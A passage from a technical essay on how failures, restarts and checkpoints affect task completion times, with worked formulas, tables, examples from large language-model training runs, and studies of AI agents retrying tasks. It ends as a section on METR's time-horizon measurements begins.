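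In the 2007 version of their paper, Jelenković and Tan recommend checkpoints even for small and moderate files. Download programs already saved partial copies of large files, but on connections that fail often, fairly small files can also take a long time. *On checkpointing and heavy-tails in unreliable computing environments*, another early paper on the subject, also warns of power-law completion times when checkpointing is done badly.

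### Tasks with a maximum length

No real task is infinitely long. Networks limit the size of a packet, and people abandon programs that take too long. If no task is longer than some limit b, every moment of X is finite, and the tail cannot follow a power law forever. Asmussen and colleagues prove that it eventually falls like e^(−γ(b)x), the exponential tail for a task of length b, divided by a power of x that depends on how many tasks have lengths close to b.

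How much comfort this offers depends on where the exponential decline begins. Jelenković and Skiani (2012), in *Distribution of the Number of Retransmissions of Bounded Documents*, studied this under the assumption F̄(t) = P(U > t)^α used above, before lengths are cut off at b. With a limit in place, the success probability Z cannot fall below P(U > b), so the last integral has to start there instead of at zero. Apart from a factor close to 1, this gives

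P(N ≥ n) ≈ (α/n^α) · ∫ y^(α−1) e^(−y) dy, with y running from n·P(U > b) to infinity.

While n is much smaller than 1/P(U > b), the lower limit is close to zero and the formula is the same power law as before. Once n is much larger, the integral shrinks exponentially. The cut-off is therefore near

n ≈ 1/P(U > b),

which is the expected number of attempts for a task of the maximum length. The lighter the tail of the failure times, the smaller P(U > b) is, and the longer the power law lasts. Tan and colleagues describe the same pattern as a "power-law body" followed by an exponential tail.

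With a constant failure rate β, the cut-off is at e^(βb) attempts, so it grows exponentially with the limit b. The table below assumes a half-life of two hours, exponentially distributed task lengths with a mean of four hours, and a system that refuses any task above the limit. Without a limit, the mean completion time would be infinite.

| Longest task accepted (hours) | Share of tasks refused | Cut-off (attempts) | Mean completion time (hours) |
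|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 16 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 1.8% | 256 | 25 |
| 32 | 0.03% | 65,536 | 154 |
| 64 | 0.00001% | 4.3 billion | 3,600 |

A limit of 64 hours excludes only one task in nine million, but it reduces the mean from infinity to 3,600 hours. This mean depends more on the limit than on typical tasks, and it would change if the limit were 65 hours. It is also nearly useless as a forecast, because it depends on tasks so rare that most batches would contain none of them. At a limit of eight hours, however, the objection is correct, because the power law holds over only a short range before the cut-off and the mean is modest.

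The maximum task length is one of the most important facts about the system when α is below 1, but it matters much less when α is above 1. For tasks averaging two hours, the mean completion time is 6.5 hours with no limit and 5.7 hours with a limit of 16 hours. If α is well above 1, one can usually ignore the limit when calculating the mean, though perhaps not the variance.

### Drawing a new job after each failure

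The power law disappears under the replace rule. Long jobs still occur, but the system does not have to keep retrying the same one.

The difference is clearest when task lengths and failure times have the same distribution, so a new job has an even chance of success on its first attempt. Under restart, each failure is evidence that the job is long. By the ranking argument, a job that has failed k times succeeds on its next attempt with probability 1/(k + 2), which is 1% after 98 failures. Under replace, each attempt involves a new job, so the chance of success stays at 1/2. The number of failures is therefore geometric, and there is no mixture of easy and hard tasks to produce a power law.

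When job lengths are exponential with rate λ and the failure rate is constant, the completion time under replace is exponential with mean 1/λ, the same as without failures. The job in progress finishes at rate λ however long it has been running, and a failure only replaces it with another job that also finishes at rate λ. The formula for the Laplace transform under replace agrees, since it reduces to λ/(s + λ).

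With a mean job length of four hours and a half-life of two hours, the system completes a job every four hours on average. The chance of waiting more than 100 hours for a completion is about one in 70 billion, compared with 7% under restart. But the completed jobs average only 1.7 hours, because failures remove most of the long ones. About 58% of the working time goes into jobs the system abandons.

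## How checkpoints make expected time grow in proportion to length

Checkpoints limit how much work a failure can destroy. Suppose they divide a task of length t into K equal segments, and suppose for now that saving and reloading take no time. Each segment is then a small restart task of its own. Because a constant failure rate is memoryless, the restart formula applies to each segment separately, and adding the K means gives

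E[X] = K(e^(βt/K) − 1)/β.

With a half-life of two hours and hourly checkpoints, the eight-hour job has eight segments that take about 1.2 hours each on average. Its expected time is 9.6 hours, compared with 43 hours without checkpoints.

Saving usually takes some time. If each save takes time c and a failure during a save destroys the segment, the system has to run for t/K + c without failing to complete and save a segment, and this sum replaces t/K in the exponent. The table shows the eight-hour job with instantaneous saves and with three-minute saves, including one at the end of the job.

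| Segments | Length of each | Expected time, free saves (hours) | Expected time, three-minute saves (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| 2 | 4 hours | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 1 hour | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| 16 | 30 minutes | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 32 | 15 minutes | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| 64 | 7.5 minutes | 8.2 | 11.5 |

A single checkpoint halfway through cuts 26 hours from the expected 43, and each further doubling of the number of segments cuts less. If saves take no time, the expected time approaches the eight hours of the resume rule. If each save takes three minutes, the expected time starts to rise again somewhere beyond 16 segments, because the additional saves then take more time than they avoid in repeated work.

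Checkpoints also make the total time much more predictable. The segments are independent, so their variances add. For the eight-hour job with hourly saves that take no time, the standard deviation is 1.1 hours, compared with 37 hours when failures restart it from scratch.

The calculation assumes that the system detects failures immediately. If only a test just before each save detects errors, the late-detection formula gives an average time of h·e^(βh) for a segment of length h. The eight-hour job then takes an average of 11.3 hours with hourly tests and saves, compared with 51 hours with hourly tests but no saves.

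### Fixed spacing or a fixed number of segments

If the spacing h stays the same for tasks of every length, then K = t/h and the formula becomes

E[X] = t · (e^(βh) − 1)/(βh).

The fraction does not contain t, so expected time is proportional to task length. (When t is not a multiple of h, the last segment is shorter and the total is slightly smaller.) The ratios in the restart table now apply to each segment instead of the whole task, and are 1.2 for one-hour segments, 1.4 for two-hour segments and 5.4 for eight-hour segments.

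If the number of checkpoints stays the same, the exponent still contains t, so expected time again grows exponentially for longer tasks. This is easy to miss because eight segments and hourly segments are the same for an eight-hour job.

| Ideal time (hours) | Expected time under restart (hours) | Expected time with eight segments (hours) | Expected time with hourly segments (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
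| 8 | 43 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 736 | 23 | 19 |
| 32 | 189,000 | 69 | 38 |
| 64 | 12 billion | 346 | 76 |
| 128 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 5,900 | 153 |

Using a fixed number of segments, K, is still far better than restarting from scratch because it divides the exponent by K. However, the expected time continues to grow exponentially with task length. This is true of a program that saves at the end of each of its eight stages, if longer tasks mean longer stages.

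A rougher argument explains why fixed spacing works. A task of length t meets about βt failures, and each wastes about h/2 of work because, on average, it strikes near the middle of a segment. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, uses the same estimate. The total wasted time is then about βt·h/2, which is proportional to t. For the eight-hour job with hourly saves, this comes to 1.4 hours, slightly less than the true 1.6, because it leaves out failures during repeated work.

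Reliability also matters less with checkpoints than under restart. Doubling the half-life from two hours to four cuts the expected time from 9.6 hours to 8.7 with hourly checkpoints, and from 43 hours to 17 under restart. With checkpoints, the relative delay depends on how the half-life compares with the segment length, and a one-hour segment is already short compared with a two-hour half-life.

Proportional growth also requires each save to take the same amount of time. If each save has to write out everything done so far, the save time c increases with each segment, and so does the risk of a failure during the save. The expected time per segment then rises exponentially with the segment's position in the task, so the total eventually grows exponentially again.

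### The cost of saving and recovery

Bougeret and colleagues give the exact mean when saves and recovery both take time. Let C be the time for each save, and let D and R again be the downtime and the reloading time after a failure. Then

expected elapsed time = K · e^(βR) · (1/β + D) · (e^(β(t/K + C)) − 1).

This is their formula for a job without checkpoints, with t/K + C in place of t, multiplied by the number of segments. The last factor is the expected number of failures before the system finishes and saves a segment. For the eight-hour job with hourly segments and three-minute saves, it is 0.44, so the whole job has about 3.5 expected failures. Half an hour of downtime after each failure raises the expected time from 10.1 to 11.9 hours, and half an hour of reloading instead raises it to 12.0. If the checkpoint spacing is fixed, saving, downtime and reloading change the time per segment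 but not the number of segments, so the total is still proportional to t.

Bougeret and colleagues also proved that equal spacing is best under a constant failure rate, which they describe as "folklore" that nobody had rigorously proved before. After a failure, the remaining work and the risk of another failure are the same as at the start of the failed segment, so a plan that depends only on these two facts chooses the same segment length again. Every run therefore works through the same list of lengths h₁, h₂, …, h_K, regardless of when failures occur. In the best plan, this list is finite because every save takes time.

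For a given K, minimising the expected time then means minimising

e^(β(h₁ + C)) + e^(β(h₂ + C)) + … + e^(β(h_K + C)),

where the lengths add up to t. The exponential function is convex, so making one segment longer adds more to the sum than making another shorter by the same amount removes. The sum is therefore smallest when all the lengths are equal. The proof ends by differentiating the resulting formula to find the best K, and the authors note that randomised plans cannot do better.

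Uneven spacing can greatly increase the expected time. With one checkpoint that takes no time to save, the eight-hour job has an expected time of 17.3 hours if the checkpoint is at hour four, 23.1 hours if it is at hour two, and 31.0 hours if it is at hour one.

The proof depends on the memoryless property. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues write that nobody knows the optimal strategy for other continuous failure distributions. If the failure rate falls during an attempt, a checkpoint can make the task slower.

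### The longest gap and the tail

The longest segment also determines how likely very long delays are. Under restart, the tail for a task of fixed length falls like e^(−γ(t)x), and more slowly for longer tasks. With checkpoints, the total is a sum of segment times that each have a tail of this kind, and the slowest-falling tail eventually outweighs the others. If the longest segment has length h* and no other is as long, Asmussen gives

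P(X > x) ≈ C·e^(−γ(h*)x),

where C is a constant. If all K segments have the same length, any of them can cause the delay and several can share it, which adds a factor:

P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(K−1)·e^(−γ(t/K)x).

For the eight-hour job without checkpoints, the chance that the job is still unfinished eventually halves every 26 hours. With a checkpoint at hour one, the longest gap is seven hours and the chance halves every 17 hours. With a checkpoint at hour four, the longest gap is four hours and the chance halves about every four hours, apart from the slowly growing factor x. Both plans use one checkpoint, and the difference comes entirely from the length of the longest gap.

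Placing checkpoints at random is much less effective against extreme delays. If K − 1 checkpoints fall at independent, uniformly random moments, Asmussen finds a tail of

P(X > x) ≈ C·e^(−γ(t)x)/x^(K−1).

The exponential rate is the same as for a task with no checkpoints, because long delays come mostly from the rare runs in which the checkpoints cluster near one end of the task and leave a gap almost as long as the task itself. The factor 1/x^(K−1) reflects how rarely this happens.

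Asmussen also proves that if the failure rate is constant or rises during an attempt, equally spaced checkpoints give the lowest probability that total completion time exceeds x, and having no checkpoints gives the highest. This holds for every x, not just extreme values.

### Checkpoints on tasks of random length

Asmussen and colleagues proved that if a failed task restarts from scratch, total completion time always has a heavy tail when task lengths are random and have no upper limit. Whether checkpoints remove that tail depends on whether they are spaced at fixed intervals.

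Suppose task lengths have an exponential or gamma-like tail and the system saves after every h hours of work. No segment between saves is longer than h, so the tail of a segment's completion time can't decay very slowly. The number of segments has a geometrically decaying tail, so the sum of their completion times has an exponential tail. If the task had to restart from scratch after each failure, the total would have a power-law tail instead.

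When task lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of four hours, restarting from scratch gives an infinite mean completion time and a 7% chance of exceeding 100 hours. Hourly checkpoints that take no time to save reduce the mean to 4.7 hours and the chance of exceeding 100 hours to about one in a billion. With these checkpoints, the chance that a task is still unfinished eventually halves every 3.4 hours, compared with every 2.8 hours if nothing ever failed.

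Checkpoints cannot remove a power-law tail in the task lengths, because a task never takes less than its ideal time, but they can stop failures from making the tail much worse. A long task takes about (e^(βh) − 1)/(βh) times its ideal time, so the tail of X is the tail of T stretched by that factor. In the earlier example with P(T > t) = 1/t², about 0.3% of tasks take more than 1,000 hours under restart, and the tail is heavier than any power law. With hourly checkpoints that take no time to save, the share is about 1.4 in a million, and the tail falls like 1/x² again.

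A fixed number of segments leaves a power law even when the lengths are exponential. To find its exponent, suppose P(T > t) = e^(−λt) and the system divides every task into K equal segments. On a long task, each segment takes a nearly exponential time with mean e^(βT/K)/β, and the segments are independent once T is given. The total is therefore about

X ≈ G·e^(βT/K)/β,

where G is the sum of K independent exponential variables with mean 1. The total exceeds x when e^(βT/K) exceeds βx/G, which requires a task length of at least (K/β)·ln(βx/G). The probability of such a length is

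(G/(βx))^(Kλ/β),

and averaging over G gives

P(X > x) ≈ [Γ(K + Kλ/β)/Γ(K)] · 1/(βx)^(Kλ/β).

The exponent is Kλ/β, or K times the restart exponent α. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the restart result. Averaging the fixed-length mean over T supports the exponent, since it gives

E[X] = 1/(λ − β/K) if λ > β/K,

and an infinite mean otherwise. The condition λ > β/K is the same as Kλ/β > 1.

| Checkpoints on tasks averaging four hours | Tail exponent | Mean completion time (hours) |
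|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | infinite |
| Two equal segments | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| Four equal segments | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Eight equal segments | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Every hour | none (exponential tail) | 4.7 |

For these tasks, eight segments give a mean completion time almost as short as hourly checkpoints do. If the average task grew to 32 hours, however, eight segments would leave an exponent of 0.72, the same as for four-hour tasks with no checkpoints, and the mean would again be infinite. With hourly checkpoints, the mean would be about 38 hours.

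In his lecture slides, Asmussen gives a different exponent for this case, α + K − 1, and comments that each checkpoint improves the power by 1. This looks like an error, because the exponent for 32-hour tasks in eight segments would then be 7.1, which implies a finite mean and variance, but the mean is infinite.

### Long-run efficiency with irregular checkpoints

Many programs save at convenient points rather than at fixed intervals. Sodre models this case as a task that never ends, with gaps between checkpoints that are independent random draws from one distribution. Efficiency is the long-run ratio of saved progress to total time spent, including failures.

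With a constant failure rate, each gap acts as a restart task. If H is the length of a gap, the average progress per gap is E[H] and the average time is the restart mean, averaged over H. The efficiency therefore works out as

βE[H] / (E[e^(βH)] − 1).

With a two-hour half-life, this is 84% for gaps of exactly one hour and 65% for exponentially distributed gaps that average one hour. The difference comes from the occasional long gap, which the system may have to restart many times. Sodre relates this to the inspection paradox, the fact that a random moment is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. Failures tend to occur in long gaps, so the gap the system has to repeat is typically longer than average.

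Efficiency is zero if the gaps between checkpoints, which must be repeated after a failure, have a heavier tail than the failure time. For exponential gaps, efficiency falls to zero once their average length reaches the mean failure time, here 2.9 hours. The system still finishes every gap eventually, but the time spent grows so much faster than the work saved that the ratio of work to time approaches zero. If every gap were exactly 2.9 hours long, efficiency would be 58%. Any upper limit on gap length keeps efficiency above zero, so a program that saves at convenient points can avoid the problem by also saving whenever a set time has passed since the last save.

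### Training runs that depend on checkpoints

Training a large language model illustrates these formulas. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) usually work in lockstep for weeks, so a failure of one stops them all. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on effective training.

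Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent run, in which the company pretrained a 501-billion-parameter language model on 6,144 GPUs in 21.9 days. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and in the remaining 20.2 days the job had to recover 103 times, or once every 4.7 hours. The steps that counted towards the final model took 77.0% of the 21.9 days, or about 405 hours.

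Those 405 hours are 86 times the average interval between recoveries. If the failure rate was constant, an attempt without checkpoints would have finished with probability e^(−86), about one in 10³⁷, and the expected time under restart would have been about 10³⁴ years. The exact figure is unreliable because real failures are not perfectly random. Even with a failure rate ten times lower, restarting would have taken about 30 years on average.

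With checkpoints, failures and recoveries took about 3.3 days in total, an average of 47 minutes per recovery. The median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. The rest of the 47 minutes was mainly lost progress and slower recoveries. Reflection AI relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with several fixes, including a different checkpoint frequency and better fault detection. The productive share then rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

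The formulas also leave out the slowdown after each restart in this run. The GPUs took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it had fully recovered. The productive share does not count this slowdown as lost time, so it somewhat understates the effect of failures.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives enough detail to compare the model with measurements. On a cluster of 504 GPUs, training ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or once every 56.2 hours. In the main phase, the job saved its state every 2.23 hours, and each save took about 18 seconds. The constant-rate model predicts an average loss of 1.1 hours of work per failure, and the measured loss was 0.98 hours. The agreement is partly luck, because some of the terminations happened when operators stopped the job shortly after a save. With these values,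 the formula of Bougeret and colleagues implies that saves and repeated work add 2.2% to the ideal time, the same as Lablup's own estimate. Reloading, which took 33 minutes on average, adds about another 1%.

Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that a job on p processors fails about p times as often as a job on one. Reflection AI used about 12 times as many GPUs as Lablup and had interruptions about 12 times as often. This is a surprisingly close fit, since the two used different hardware and counted failures differently.

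On larger clusters, a checkpoint interval that was short compared with the time between failures can become long. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta achieved 95–97% effective training time. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute stall after each, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

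That estimate counts only the stalls. *PHOENIX* (2026), which proposes another recovery system, adds the time spent repeating steps since the last checkpoint. Meta's jobs commonly write a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or about every 33 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes on average, only about one in six intervals between checkpoints would pass without a failure. If the whole job had to go back to those checkpoints, the formula of Bougeret and colleagues would give an effective share of about 20%.

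Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this loss by training several copies of the model in parallel, each on thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its copy stops. That copy later fetches the current state from a healthy one instead of returning to an old checkpoint. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which they estimate would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%.

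## Failure rates that change during an attempt

Expected restart time grows exponentially with task length only when the failure rate is constant. In the general formula for the mean, which divides the average length of an attempt by its chance of success, the average length levels off at the mean failure time E[U] as tasks get longer, provided that this is finite. Writing X(t) for the total completion time of a task of length t,

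E[X(t)] ≈ E[U]/P(U > t).

Asmussen proves that in systems with several components and random repair times, the mean completion time also grows like 1/P(U > t), but with a different constant. How fast restart time grows therefore depends on how quickly long failure-free runs become rare.

### Weibull and power-law failure times

Engineers often describe failure times with the Weibull distribution,

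P(U > t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s is the scale and k the shape. The failure rate at time t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1). It falls during an attempt if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. Restart time for long tasks grows like exp((t/s)^k).

Shapes below 1 are common in practice. Bougeret and colleagues list published fits to failure records from real computer systems, with shapes from 0.33 to 0.78. Gus Hamilton's fit to data on AI agents also gives shapes below 1.

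Suppose k is 0.6 and the median failure time is two hours, the same as the half-life in the earlier examples. The failure rate then falls from about 0.27 per hour after one hour to 0.07 after 32 hours. A new attempt has a 50% chance of surviving two hours, but one that has run for 30 hours has an 87% chance of surviving two more. A single attempt at a 32-hour task succeeds about 2.6% of the time, compared with 1 in 65,536 under a constant rate.

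Power-law failure times have a survival function such as

P(U > t) = 1/(1 + t/c)^b,

and restart time then grows only polynomially. For b = 2, the general formula gives exactly

E[X(t)] = t(1 + t/c),

so doubling the length of a long task roughly quadruples its expected time. If b is below 1, the mean failure time is infinite and the expected restart time of a long task is about t/(1 − b). Growth is then proportional to length even without checkpoints.

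All three distributions in this table have a median failure time of two hours.

| Ideal time (hours) | Expected restart time, constant rate (hours) | Weibull, k = 0.6 (hours) | Power law, b = 2 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 43 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 | 736 | 48 | 69 |
| 32 | 189,000 | 198 | 244 |
| 64 | 12 billion | 1,400 | 912 |

The distributions are nearly indistinguishable for two-hour tasks, so data on short tasks are little help in predicting how long ones will behave. A rising failure rate makes long tasks much harder to complete. With k = 2 and the same median, the eight-hour job succeeds once in 65,536 attempts and takes about 140,000 hours on average.

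### When a checkpoint slows a task

If the failure rate falls during an attempt, an attempt that has survived for a while is less likely to fail soon than a new one, and a checkpoint can remove this advantage. Asmussen gives a general counterexample, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a task takes two hours, half of all attempts fail at a time uniformly distributed over the first hour, and no attempt fails after that.

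Under restart, there is one failure on average before the first success. It wastes half an hour, so the two-hour task takes 2.5 hours on average. If a checkpoint at one hour takes no time to save and the failure process starts afresh there, each one-hour segment has one failure on average, and the task takes 3 hours. The second hour has no risk of failure in an unbroken run, but the checkpoint exposes it to the early failures again.

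By Asmussen's theorem on equally spaced checkpoints, this cannot happen if the failure rate never falls. For the mean, there is a short proof. Divide a task into parts of length a and b, and split the restart mean accordingly:

E[X(a + b)] = (1/S(a + b)) ∫₀ᵃ S(u) du + ∫₀ᵇ S(a + v)/S(a + b) dv.

The first term is at least E[X(a)], because S(a + b) is no larger than S(a). In the second term, the ratio S(a + v)/S(a + b) depends on the failure rate between ages a + v and a + b. If the rate never falls, this ratio is at least S(v)/S(b), the corresponding ratio for a new attempt. The second term is then at least E[X(b)], so the undivided task takes at least as long on average as its two parts combined.

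Asmussen goes further in his slides and ranks any fixed set of checkpoints ahead of random ones. This seems to be a mistake, because for the eight-hour job with a constant failure rate, a checkpoint at hour one gives a mean completion time of 31 hours, while one at a uniformly random moment gives about 25.

A falling rate does not by itself make checkpoints harmful. For Weibull failure times, the general formula can be expanded as

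E[X(t)]/t = 1 + z/(a + 1) + z²/((a + 1)(a + 2)) + …, with a = 1/k and z = (t/s)^k.

Every term increases with t, so longer tasks take more time per hour of work for any shape k. Checkpoints that take no time therefore reduce the mean completion time, even if each one resets the system to new. With k = 0.6, hourly checkpoints cut the mean for the 32-hour task from 198 hours to 38. Checkpoints are harmful in Asmussen's example because the risk of failure falls to zero after the first hour, a much sharper change than a Weibull distribution allows.

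### Whether a resumed attempt counts as new or old

The counterexample assumes that the failure rate depends on the time since the last checkpoint. That may well be right if each checkpoint shuts the program down and starts it again, but if the program saves a copy of its state and keeps running, there is no restart to reset the failure rate.

In the model of Bougeret and colleagues, the failure rate depends on the time since the last failure, and a checkpoint doesn't reset that time. A checkpoint that takes no time therefore can't delay completion, whatever the failure distribution. If two runs fail at the same times and only one uses checkpoints, that run has at least as much work done after every failure, so it can't finish later.

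In another model, the failure rate depends on the position in the task, perhaps because the opening steps are the hardest. A task resumed from the middle then has the same failure rate as it had at that point in the earlier attempt. The table applies all three assumptions to the two-hour task.

| What determines the failure rate | No checkpoint | Checkpoint at one hour | Checkpoint at half an hour |
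|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last checkpoint or failure | 2.5 hours | 3 hours | 2.58 hours |
| Time since the last failure | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.33 hours |
| Position in the task | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.21 hours |

When the failure rate rises with age, a job finishes sooner on average if resumed work counts as new. The eight-hour job with k = 2 and hourly checkpoints takes 9 hours on average if each checkpoint makes the system new, and about 20 hours if the system keeps its age, including after a failure.

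Bougeret and colleagues describe a version of this choice on large computers, where operators can respond to one processor's failure by rebooting only that processor or all of them. With Weibull failures of shape 0.7, a processor is most likely to fail just after a reboot, so rebooting healthy processors raises their risk of failure. If each processor fails once in 125 years on average and each repair takes a minute, a machine with 65,536 processors fails about every 17 hours when operators reboot only the failed one, and about every 10 minutes when they reboot them all.

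### Failure rates that follow the wall clock

Sometimes failures depend on the time of day or on how busy a shared system is, rather than on the age of the attempt. *Time inhomogeneity in longest gap and longest run problems* studies this case, with failures arriving at a rate μ(x) that depends on the time x since the task first began. Restarting the task does not reset x.

A task under restart may then never finish, even though every attempt has some chance of success. For a task of length t, the critical rate is (ln x)/t. Suppose μ(x) is h times this. An attempt that begins at a late time x succeeds with probability of about

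e^(−tμ(x)) = x^(−h).

Attempts begin about as often as failures occur, so the expected number of successes after some late time is about the integral of x^(−h)μ(x) from that time onward. If h is above 1, the integral is finite and there is a positive chance that no attempt ever succeeds, whereas the task is certain to finish if h is below 1.

The critical rate rises very slowly. For the eight-hour job, it is 0.58 failures per hour after 100 hours and 1.15 after 10,000 hours. With hourly checkpoints, the system needs only one failure-free hour at a time, so the critical rate is eight times as high. Checkpoints that take no time can't slow a task in this model, since they don't affect when failures occur.

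### Errors bred by earlier errors

An AI agent's age depends largely on its *context*, the record of instructions, actions and results that a language model reads before each step. Restarting normally clears the context, while resuming from a checkpoint may keep it, along with any mistakes it contains.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as that share rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history contained no errors. Removing the history reduced the effect.

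The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every previous answer was wrong. Most current agents also reason first, so the result may apply less to them than to the models of 2025. The effect also cannot change the failure rate of a task that ends at the first error, because the context contains no errors before then. It matters when an agent continues after an error or retries with the failed attempt still in its context.

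Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models such retries. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with a lower probability p₁, which makes the expected number of attempts

1 + (1 − p₀)/p₁

instead of 1/p₀. He estimates p₀ = 0.761 and p₁ = 0.113 from the results of one commercial coding agent, which solved 76.1% of a set of programming problems in one attempt and 81.2% in three. The model would then need 3.1 attempts on average, compared with 1.3 if retries were as good as first attempts.

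This is weak evidence for contaminated context. Yang chose p₁ to match the three-attempt figure, so the close fit is automatic. Problems of unequal difficulty would produce the same pattern, as they can in Huang's data. Yang's own comparison suggests that unequal difficulty has a large effect. An agent that started afresh each time solved 49.5% of problems within five attempts, whereas independent attempts with its first-try success rate would have solved 86.7%.

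Keeping the context can also help. *When to Intervene* (2026) studies agents that had already recovered from one error without outside help. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The agents may have learned something useful from the earlier recovery, though some types of error may just be easier to fix.

Clearing an agent's context but keeping its files is only a partial restart. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested this on four difficult programming tasks where an agent often got stuck producing invalid commands. They deleted the conversation but kept the files after three invalid commands in a row. Runs no longer ended with the agent stuck in this way, but it solved none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the intervention, and the average cost rose by 57%. The sample is too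 small to show that the intervention did harm, but the old conversation was evidently not the only problem. Mistaken edits left in the files may also have contributed.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the two kinds of state more carefully. They paused agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task, changed the record in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The wrong value was still in place at the handover, but the new model could correct it. They measured the share of the next few values, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

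| Record given to the model | Correct values at the end |
|---|---|
| Original record, including the error | 50% |
| Record altered to show the correct value as already entered | 44% |
| Original record with an uninformative note | 51% |
| Original record with a note describing the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

When the error remained, a record that showed no error was therefore worse than an accurate one. The note's benefit depends largely on it containing the right answer, which a real system may not have. The mismatch between the record and the actual values also arises without tampering. In 393 of the 1,074 original runs that the agent declared finished, a wrong value remained that the agent's record listed as successfully set.

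A sound checkpoint for an agent therefore has to restore the context and the files to matching states. If both predate the error, the resumed agent is free of the error and its influence, but it also has no warning and may repeat the mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues describe an experiment by Gumaan in which small models repeated a failed call most often after their record of that call had been deleted.

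### Dividing a plan among fresh agents

Some analysts of AI agents argue that if the failure rate falls during an attempt, dividing a long plan among fresh agents is worse than having one agent retry the whole plan. Suppose failure times follow a Weibull distribution with k = 0.7 and a median of 40 hours. One agent has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour plan. A fresh agent has a 69% chance of completing a 16-hour part, but the chance that ten agents all succeed is 0.69¹⁰, or 2.6%. One agent with ten attempts at the whole plan has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

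The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is unequal. The single agent gets ten attempts, while each fresh agent gets only one. If fresh agents may also retry their parts, the plan becomes a task with nine intermediate checkpoints, and the result reverses:

| When failures come to light | One agent retrying the whole plan | Fresh agents retrying each part |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 384 hours | 187 hours |
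| At the end of the plan or part | 997 hours | 230 hours |

If failures are detected immediately, the advantage disappears only when each handover adds about 20 hours. The argument is right when nobody can tell whether a part has failed until the whole plan is finished, because the parts then can't be retried separately. Testing intermediate work therefore matters more here than the shape of the failure curve.

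The argument also assumes that each fresh agent goes through the risky early period. This is plausible if early failures come from misunderstanding the plan, because every new agent has to understand it. It is less plausible if the failures come from difficult opening steps that a previous agent has already completed. If long contexts or earlier mistakes raise the failure rate, fresh agents have an advantage even without retries.

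The failure rate across many tasks can fall with time even if the rate within each attempt is constant. Suppose every plan has a constant failure rate, with a half-life of eight hours for half the plans and 800 hours for the rest. The overall rate falls because the difficult plans tend to fail first and drop out. Dividing any particular plan among fresh agents doesn't change the chance that every part succeeds on the first try, because that plan's failure rate is constant. Success rates at different task lengths can't be used to distinguish this from a failure rate that really falls during an attempt. That would require replacing agents partway through the same tasks and comparing the results.

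### When deliberate restarts save time

Restarting an attempt that is still running can also save time, but only if a new attempt may take a different length of time. Suppose a randomised search takes one hour with probability 1/2 and 100 hours otherwise. It takes 50.5 hours on average if left to finish, but two hours on average if it is restarted whenever an hour passes without success.

Whether to restart depends on the *completion rate*, the chance of finishing in the next moment given that the attempt has not yet finished. There is more reason to restart if this rate falls during an attempt, and more reason to wait if it rises. The best cutoff, the time at which to abandon an attempt and restart, depends on the distribution of running times, which is often unknown. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman showed in 1993 that a universal schedule of short and occasionally longer runs has an expected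 time within a logarithmic factor of that of the best fixed cutoff.

That guarantee applies when time is unlimited, but agents usually have a budget. Jain and Vedam compared cutoffs on seven programming tasks with a total of 30 model calls per task. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually finished early, restarting after 16 calls raised the estimated success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The whole gain came from one attempt and did not recur on new tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than 16 calls, the same cutoff lowered the success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%. The schedules of Luby and colleagues scored zero with that model because none included a run long enough to finish.

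A program that predicts failure does not settle the matter either, because a new attempt may fail as well. Suppose half of the running attempts would eventually succeed, and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of both successes and failures. If a new attempt has probability p of finishing within the remaining budget, restarting on every alarm changes the success rate by

0.45p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05.

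Restarting gains 35 percentage points if p is 0.8 and loses 5 if p is 0, although the monitor is equally accurate in both cases.

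## How often AI agents succeed on one attempt

Whether a failed AI agent is worth restarting depends on how likely a new attempt is to succeed. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that relates an agent's success rate on a task to the time a skilled human needs for it.

### METR's time horizon

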